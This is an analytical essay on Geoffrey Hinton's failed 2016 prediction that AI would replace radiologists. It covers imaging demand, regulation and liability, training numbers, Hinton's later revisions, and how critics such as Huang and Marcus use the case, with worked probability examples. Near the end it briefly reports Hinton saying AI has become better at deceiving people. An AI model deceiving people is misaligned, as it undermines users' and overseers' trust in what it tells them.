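Older people need more imaging, but ageing alone adds demand slowly. Diagnostic Imaging's *Forecasting Supply and Demand in Radiology in 2055* covers a projection that applies 2022 rates of use to the future American population. In that projection, CT use grows by 25.1 per cent by 2055, with population growth contributing 17.1 percentage points and ageing only 6.2. Caseloads grew by about 25 per cent in the seven years to 2025. CT use and caseloads are somewhat different measures, but caseloads grew too quickly for ageing to explain much of the recent rise.

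Part of the shortage comes from radiologists leaving. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that 1.1 per cent of them left the workforce in 2014, 2.0 per cent in 2019 (before the pandemic) and 2.5 per cent in 2022. In a workforce of about 37,000, the increase from 2014 to 2022 means roughly 500 more departures a year. Vacancies and high pay partly reflect these losses, so they overstate how much demand has grown.

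### A worked example

A short calculation shows how the reading share and the number of scans combine. Set today's labour at 1 and assume that all other work grows in step with scan volume:

labour needed = (reading share × reading time left + other work) × scan volume

For a hospital radiologist who spends 36 per cent of the day reading, suppose that software halves reading time while scans increase by 25 per cent:

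(0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64) × 1.25 = 0.82 × 1.25 = 1.025

The hospital would need slightly more radiologists than before. The table shows the same calculation for fully automated reading and for a remote radiologist who spends 90 per cent of their time reading scans. Its last column gives the growth in scans that would keep the number of jobs unchanged.

| Type of radiologist | Reading time left | Labour needed with 25% more scans | Scan growth needed to keep every job |
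|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (reads 36% of the time) | Half | 1.025 | 22% |
| Hospital (reads 36% of the time) | None | 0.80 | 56% |
| Remote (reads 90% of the time) | Half | 0.69 | 82% |
| Remote (reads 90% of the time) | None | 0.13 | 900% |

These results depend a good deal on the assumption about other work. More scans bring more phone calls and procedures, but not necessarily more teaching or meetings. If other work stayed fixed, the first result would be 0.865, and the hospital would need 13.5 per cent fewer radiologists.

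Halving reading time is realistic for breast screening. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites a British trial in which replacing the second reader with AI cut human reading by 46 per cent, close to the 44 per cent in Sweden's MASAI trial. Both trials started with two readers per mammogram, so there was a lot of reading to cut. Elsewhere the savings look smaller. Chang says that Rad AI's tools save a radiologist close to an hour a shift. In Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a radiologist in Utah who works remotely says that AI diagnoses on X-rays speed up the work slightly, but that somebody still has to read the images.

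Beger and colleagues disagree with one another about how many radiologists there will be in 2035. Korchi, a radiologist, expects demand for imaging to grow faster than productivity. Beger, who works for the scanner manufacturer GE HealthCare, expects higher productivity to reduce the number of radiologists, as automation has reduced jobs in other industries. Agten, also a radiologist, thinks the profession will split into a small group of highly paid specialists, another group doing hands-on procedures, and a large remote workforce checking AI output for much less money. The remote rows of the table show why radiologists who only read scans have the most to lose.

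### Signatures, billing and insurance

For now, American rules nearly rule out software that reads scans without a radiologist. The FDA has separate routes for assistive and autonomous tools and sets stricter requirements for the autonomous ones. Their makers must show that the software will reject any image that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is otherwise outside its competence, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

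IDx-DR is one of the few tools to have passed the autonomous test. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, which is not a radiologist's work. Clinics may use it only on adults not previously diagnosed with the disease, and must supply two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, centred on the macula (the middle of the retina). If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils a photograph, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

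Approval of a program does not settle who pays for its mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. Mousa reports that standard insurance contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that the insurer Berkley calls one of its clauses an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, addresses this by promising to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's errors if the clinics followed the FDA label.

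Billing rules are another barrier because Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software sign reports would lose that income and probably its malpractice cover. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that payment also influences which assistive tools hospitals adopt, and that the shortage of radiologists leads them to buy AI to add capacity rather than to replace readers.

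### Do the rules protect the job?

Some hospital executives think regulation is now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists. Mitchell Katz, a physician who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said at a forum on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he proposed having software read mammograms first and radiologists check the ones it flagged as abnormal. Software company executives told the Associated Press in 2024 that the technology was ready for automated screening but radiologists were not yet comfortable with it (Medical Xpress, 2024).

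David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same forum that a negative AI result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. After headlines about replacing radiologists, he explained in April that his point was about low-risk patients with essentially negative scans, which AI reads correctly 99.97 per cent of the time. The two figures match, but the first is the rate of cancer among women the software has cleared, while the second is a specificity, which does not measure missed cancers.

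Lubarsky also said that Westchester was "not getting rid of a single radiologist" and was turning away examinations because it lacked people to read them, according to DistilINFO's *AI Will Not Replace Radiologists, CEO Says*.

Radiologists responded angrily to Katz. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, said that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. The evidence on mammograms doesn't support that claim, since software alone matched a pair of radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, but there is much less evidence for most other scans.

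Jack Brunner, the radiology director of Los Angeles County's health department, disputed the financial case for replacing radiologists. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he puts radiology labour at less than 1 per cent of the department's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing every radiologist would save under $92 million a year, compared with the $1.2 billion deficit the department expects within four years. His objection does not answer the argument about access, since a hospital that cannot find a radiologist might still want software to read the scans.

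Seth objects that if no radiologist read the scan, the hospital, the doctor and the vendor could each deny responsibility for a missed diagnosis. Seth still thinks autonomous reading will very likely become viable eventually. Everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome: Katz employs radiologists, Brunner and Suhail are radiologists, and Seth's company sells them software.

Katz is right that the rules reserve some work for humans, most plausibly in breast screening. But the rules already permit assistive software, and only about half of American radiologists use any AI. If a program could do most of the reading and lacked only the authority to sign reports, radiologists could check its drafts quickly and reports would come out sooner. Instead, reports have taken longer over the past decade. Liability weakens this argument a little, because a radiologist who signs a report has to read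 the scan carefully enough to answer for it. Still, the delays suggest that the software's limits matter at least as much as the rules. Britain's shortage also suggests this, since Medicare's billing rules do not apply there.

### The training advice

Stopping training in 2016 would have made the present shortage much worse, and reversing the effect would have taken years. A resident explains in The New Republic (2024) that, after college, a future radiologist spends four years in medical school, a year in general medicine, four years in radiology residency and one or two years in a fellowship. Someone who entered medical school in autumn 2016 would therefore start work as a specialist in 2026 or 2027.

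If the profession were now a sixth smaller, as estimated earlier, the United States would have about 6,200 fewer radiologists than the 37,482 in the 2023 Medicare count. Replacing them would take more than four years' intake at the current 1,478 places a year, on top of the trainees needed to replace people who leave. The first of these new radiologists would finish residency five years after programmes reopened. The ACR likewise says that adding places won't fix today's shortage in the short term.

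Training too many radiologists would also have done harm, because some doctors would have spent years preparing for a shrinking specialty if software had taken over their work by 2021. But programmes could have cut their intake as soon as there was evidence of this, and the doctors already in training would still have had medical degrees. Hinton himself said his forecast might be off by five years, so it was safer to keep training radiologists.

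American programmes kept training radiologists, but the warning seems to have put some students off. The New Republic's writer knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. Figures from APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, allow a rough check. There were 55 diagnostic places for every 100 applicants in 2018, 64 in 2020 and 50 in 2023. Given the number of places, that implies about 2,000 applicants in 2018, 1,800 in 2020 and 2,350 in 2023.

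The dip is consistent with the forecast having put students off, but the data start two years after Hinton spoke and don't separate its effect from other influences on career choice. Applicant numbers fell again in 2025 and 2026. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists may discourage medical students and deepen the shortage. So far there have been enough applicants, and programmes filled at least 98 per cent of their places in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025). The forecast may have influenced which students chose radiology, but it probably had little effect on the number who became radiologists.

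## How Hinton revised the forecast and how others use it as a warning

Hinton has discussed the radiology forecast in at least three interviews since May 2025. He admits he was wrong about the timing, the demand for scans and the job itself, but he also describes the forecast as more modest than it was.

### What Hinton says now

The New York Times published Hinton's correction on 14 May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis but had not made this clear, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most images.

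Two months later the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him about it at AI for Good, a United Nations summit. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton said he had expected AI to interpret most medical images within about five years, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He said he was wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. When Thompson worked out that this meant 2031, Hinton replied that he had not meant exactly three. The same factor applied to the ten years he had also allowed would give 2046.

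Hinton gives his fullest account in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a podcast interview from June. He accepts that demand for scans is elastic and admits that he knew too little about the job. He had assumed that the whole profession worked like a former student of his, a radiologist who "didn't particularly like people" and did nothing but interpret scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he says he doesn't know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists.

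Several of these statements revise the forecast. Hinton gave up his claim about timing by conceding the factor of three, and he withdrew the inference about job losses by saying "I don't know." His points about elastic demand and the unrepresentative student correct two unstated assumptions that the 2016 argument depended on. Blaming medicine's conservatism is a weaker correction, because it suggests that the software was ready and doctors held it back. For most kinds of scan, nobody has yet shown that the software is better.

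The claim that Hinton meant only image analysis is a reinterpretation. It fits the reason he gave in 2016, but not his comparison of radiologists to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff, or his advice to stop training them. He did not mention radiologists checking the software's work, and if he had expected them to check most scans, he would have had little reason to want training stopped.

Hinton later told Big Technology that he had not thought of the remark as a public statement, and that it was "just a lecture at a hospital". He made it on a conference panel, but he mentioned there that he had said the same thing at a hospital, so he may be remembering the earlier talk.

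### How the claim grows in retelling

Others tend to overstate the forecast. Hinton said that deep learning would "do better than radiologists". Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that he declared AI would soon kill the profession, and AuntMinnie says he predicted AI would do everything radiologists can do. Smith (2025), in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*, keeps the ten-year hedge but writes that AI would "replace" them. Hinton's coyote comparison does suggest job loss, but these versions merge his claim about capability with the inference about jobs. O'Donnell and Jones's headline even cites a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area against Hinton's forecast, although his remark was about the doctors who read the images.

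Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, drew the broadest conclusions from the radiology forecast. In a podcast published on 23 September 2026, he attacked Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse. ifeng's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026) reports that Huang quoted Hinton as saying that radiologists would be "completely replaced" within five years and that medical schools should stop admitting students. Hinton's advice covered only radiology. In NewsTomato's Korean report, *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에* (2026), Huang says that all of Hinton's predictions have failed. Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) quotes Huang on AI pessimists in general: "Their track record is horrible." The only failed prediction that any of the three reports mentions is the one about radiologists.

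Huang also said that AI can already analyse medical images better than people, conceding more to Hinton than the evidence supports. Nvidia's sales depend on enthusiasm for AI, so Huang has a reason to want gloomy forecasts discredited.

### Gary Marcus's three uses of the case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, has used the remark longest. He opened his 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, with Hinton's words but left out the caveat that it might take ten years. He added that "not a single radiologist has been replaced", which addresses the claim about jobs, and answered the claim about accuracy by relying on the view that machine learning for radiology is harder than it looks.

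Marcus then looked beyond medicine, arguing that deep learning recognises patterns but fails on outliers, meaning cases unlike its training data. One program mistook an apple for an iPod because the apple had a label reading "iPod" on it. He concluded that AI needs hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols like those in algebra or ordinary computer code.

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus reviews his earlier essay point by point. He marks most of it "still true", including the line on radiologists, and calls the whole "right on the money", though he would have softened the title slightly. His review leaves out one of the essay's easier claims to test, that deep learning on its own struggles even with arithmetic.

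In 2025 Marcus used Hinton's prediction against a new target, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had said that AI might be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields as early as 2026. Marcus called this "absurd beyond words". His *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* makes Hinton's prediction the centrepiece of an imaginary hall of fame, next to Elon Musk's 2019 promise of a million robotaxis.

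### A forecast of under 1 per cent

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, use radiology in a more formal argument. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten things that must all happen, give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

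0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The radiology example affects the first number, the 60 per cent chance that somebody invents the necessary algorithms. They write that Hinton was a world-renowned expert speaking about "a narrow AI task" with plenty of research behind it, and that very little of his forecast had come true after seven years. They call this a "bearish signal", along with slow progress on driverless cars, walking robots and simulated worms. They reason that if AI can't yet do a radiologist's job, a summer camp counsellor's will be much harder for it, because there is so little training data for that job.

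The radiology case barely affects their result. Ignoring it and every other disappointment, and so raising the first number from 60 to 100 per cent, only lifts the answer from 0.4 to about 0.7 per cent. The total is low mostly because of the other nine factors, above all the 16 per cent chance that computing becomes cheap enough. They also concede in a footnote that breakthroughs in commercial medical imaging would not surprise them.

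### The warning as an argument

Put together, these writers are making roughly this argument:

1. A leading expert was certain about a narrow task.
2. He was wrong.
3. Today's forecasts about AI are bolder than his.
4. People should therefore discount today's forecasts.

Hinton was certain, except that he allowed it might take ten years, but the task was not narrow. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves quote Kevin Fischer, who won one of the first approvals for machine-learning software in radiology and hired 25 radiologists in the process. Fischer says that radiologists use a mental three-dimensional model of the brain to judge how an injury would have moved the tissue. They need to see a rare condition only once to recognise it later. A program that sorts images into categories is therefore not doing the same task.

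Hinton was an expert in neural networks, not in hospitals. Gans complains that scientists often stretch what they know into calls for action they don't fully understand. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a 2016 survey to show that jobs look easier to people who don't do them. The AI researchers surveyed expected automating AI research to take longer than automating all human tasks, which is impossible because AI research is one of those tasks.

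Hinton was wrong about the five-year deadline and wrong to advise against training radiologists. After ten years, the claim that AI would outperform radiologists was unproven but not disproved, and the inference that radiologists would then lose their jobs remains untested.

Some current forecasts are bolder. In December 2025, Hinton told CNN that within a few years AI would do software tasks that take a month, and that very few people would then be needed on software projects (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). He supported this forecast better than the one in 2016 by citing a trend in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. But he again assumed that automating tasks would eliminate jobs, without asking whether cheaper software would lead people to order more of it.

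By June 2026 he was asking that question. He told Big Technology that AI will replace all call-centre staff because demand for handling complaints about bills is not very elastic. The interviewer objected that in firms using AI for customer service, the software resets passwords while people spend longer on harder calls. Hinton was now considering demand, but he may have been repeating his other mistake about radiology, which was to judge a job from outside by its most visible task.

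Hinton is much less sure of his estimate of catastrophe than he was of his 2016 forecast, when he thought the outcome "completely obvious". Scribner notes that he calls the estimate a "wild guess", and he told Thompson that all such numbers are gut feelings. His mistake about radiologists is a reason to distrust certainty, but it is little help in judging a number he admits he can't justify. Huang is right that the 10 per cent has no scientific basis, but the failed radiology forecast doesn't help to show that.

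### How much one miss should count

Invented figures help with the last step. Suppose that reliable forecasters miss 30 per cent of calls like this one and unreliable forecasters miss 80 per cent, and that somebody starts with even odds on which kind Hinton is. One miss multiplies the odds of "unreliable" by the ratio of the two rates:

0.80 / 0.30 ≈ 2.7, which turns 50 per cent into 73 per cent.

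This works if the forecast came up at random. Now suppose that a critic went through ten of Hinton's forecasts looking for a miss. The critic will nearly always find one, whichever kind of forecaster Hinton is. If the ten are independent, the chance of at least one miss is:

reliable: 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.972

unreliable: 1 − 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1.000

The ratio is now 1.03, and 50 per cent becomes 51.

The real case lies somewhere between the two. Critics do pick it because it failed, but the New Yorker printed a version in 2017, before anyone could have scored it, so it first became known for its boldness. A complete record would be much stronger evidence than any single case. If we had all ten forecasts and three had missed, the same invented rates would give odds of about 340 to 1 in favour of "reliable". Marcus quotes a second sweeping statement by Hinton, from November 2020, that deep learning will "be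 able to do everything", but neither he nor Huang gives a list of Hinton's forecasts and their outcomes.

### The canary and the law

Gans draws a lesson from the profession's survival that doesn't depend on Hinton's reliability. People used to call radiologists the canary in the coal mine, the job to watch for signs of what AI would do to other jobs. A live canary is good evidence that the air is safe, though a dead one proves little because it may have died of something other than gas. Because radiology looked clearly at risk and is thriving, Gans is more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere. He calls the signal imperfect but very informative.

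Radiologists' continued employment is evidence about AI's effect on jobs only if their work has been exposed to AI. Gans himself writes that AI diagnosis covers a small share of what radiologists see, which suggests that most of the job has not yet been exposed.

*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a reply on the forum LessWrong to the New York Times article, argues that legal, billing and insurance rules give American radiologists special protection. In the post's random sample of ten AI radiology products, there were none that patients could legally use by themselves. Only one had a billing code, and that one also required human labour.

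Suppose, again with invented figures, that radiologists had a 90 per cent chance of thriving until 2026 if AI is never going to displace many workers, and a 30 per cent chance if it is. Their success then favours the reassuring view by 3 to 1. If legal protection raises the 30 per cent to 75, the ratio drops to 1.2 to 1, and their success is much weaker evidence.

The objection has limits, because the software's weaknesses have also protected radiologists. A commenter on the post notes that legal or social rules protect many other white-collar jobs too, so radiology may be less unusual than the post implies. The objection is strongest for occupations such as programming, where employers can use AI without anyone's permission.

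The post also complains that Hinton's words were an offhand remark or a hope, and that offhand remarks by machine-learning researchers are not reliable economic forecasts. This is sound advice, and it means one panel discussion shouldn't discredit studies of AI and wages. It is weaker as a defence of Hinton, because he often made the same joke, called the outcome obvious and repeated the claim to a magazine.

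### Forecasts that proved too cautious

A count of failed AI forecasts should also include those made by sceptics. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that it struggled even with arithmetic. By mid-2025 AI models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, as Fortune (2026) recounts. In September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion.

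These results show that his doubts about mathematical reasoning were wrong. In his 2025 essay, he also doubted that AI would do Nobel-calibre work on its own in the next few years, and the results count against that view too. The forecast he called absurd was close to correct, at least in mathematics.

Marcus has partly revised his view. After OpenAI released another batch of results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, allowed that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", meaning AI with general human-level ability. But he thought it might equally be a clever use of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, with no value outside mathematics. OpenAI had not disclosed enough to tell. If the system does depend on Lean, which works with symbols, that would support his old case for hybrid systems.

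Marcus's complaint about trustworthiness has held up better. Hinton told CNN that AI had become better at deceiving people. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) now emphasizes unreliable output and missing profits. He does not treat slow progress as a reason to relax, and he argues in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that companies cannot police themselves.

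Hinton's prediction about radiologists was too early, but he has also underestimated how fast AI in general would progress. In the CNN interview he said that AI had "progressed even faster than I thought", particularly at reasoning, and *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, by Kantrowitz, describes him saying the same in June 2026. Adding ten years to every AI forecast would have improved his prediction about radiologists but made the guesses about mathematics worse. A computer can check a proof in Lean, whereas a program that reads scans has to handle unfamiliar scanners and rare diseases, and regulators and insurers then have to accept it.
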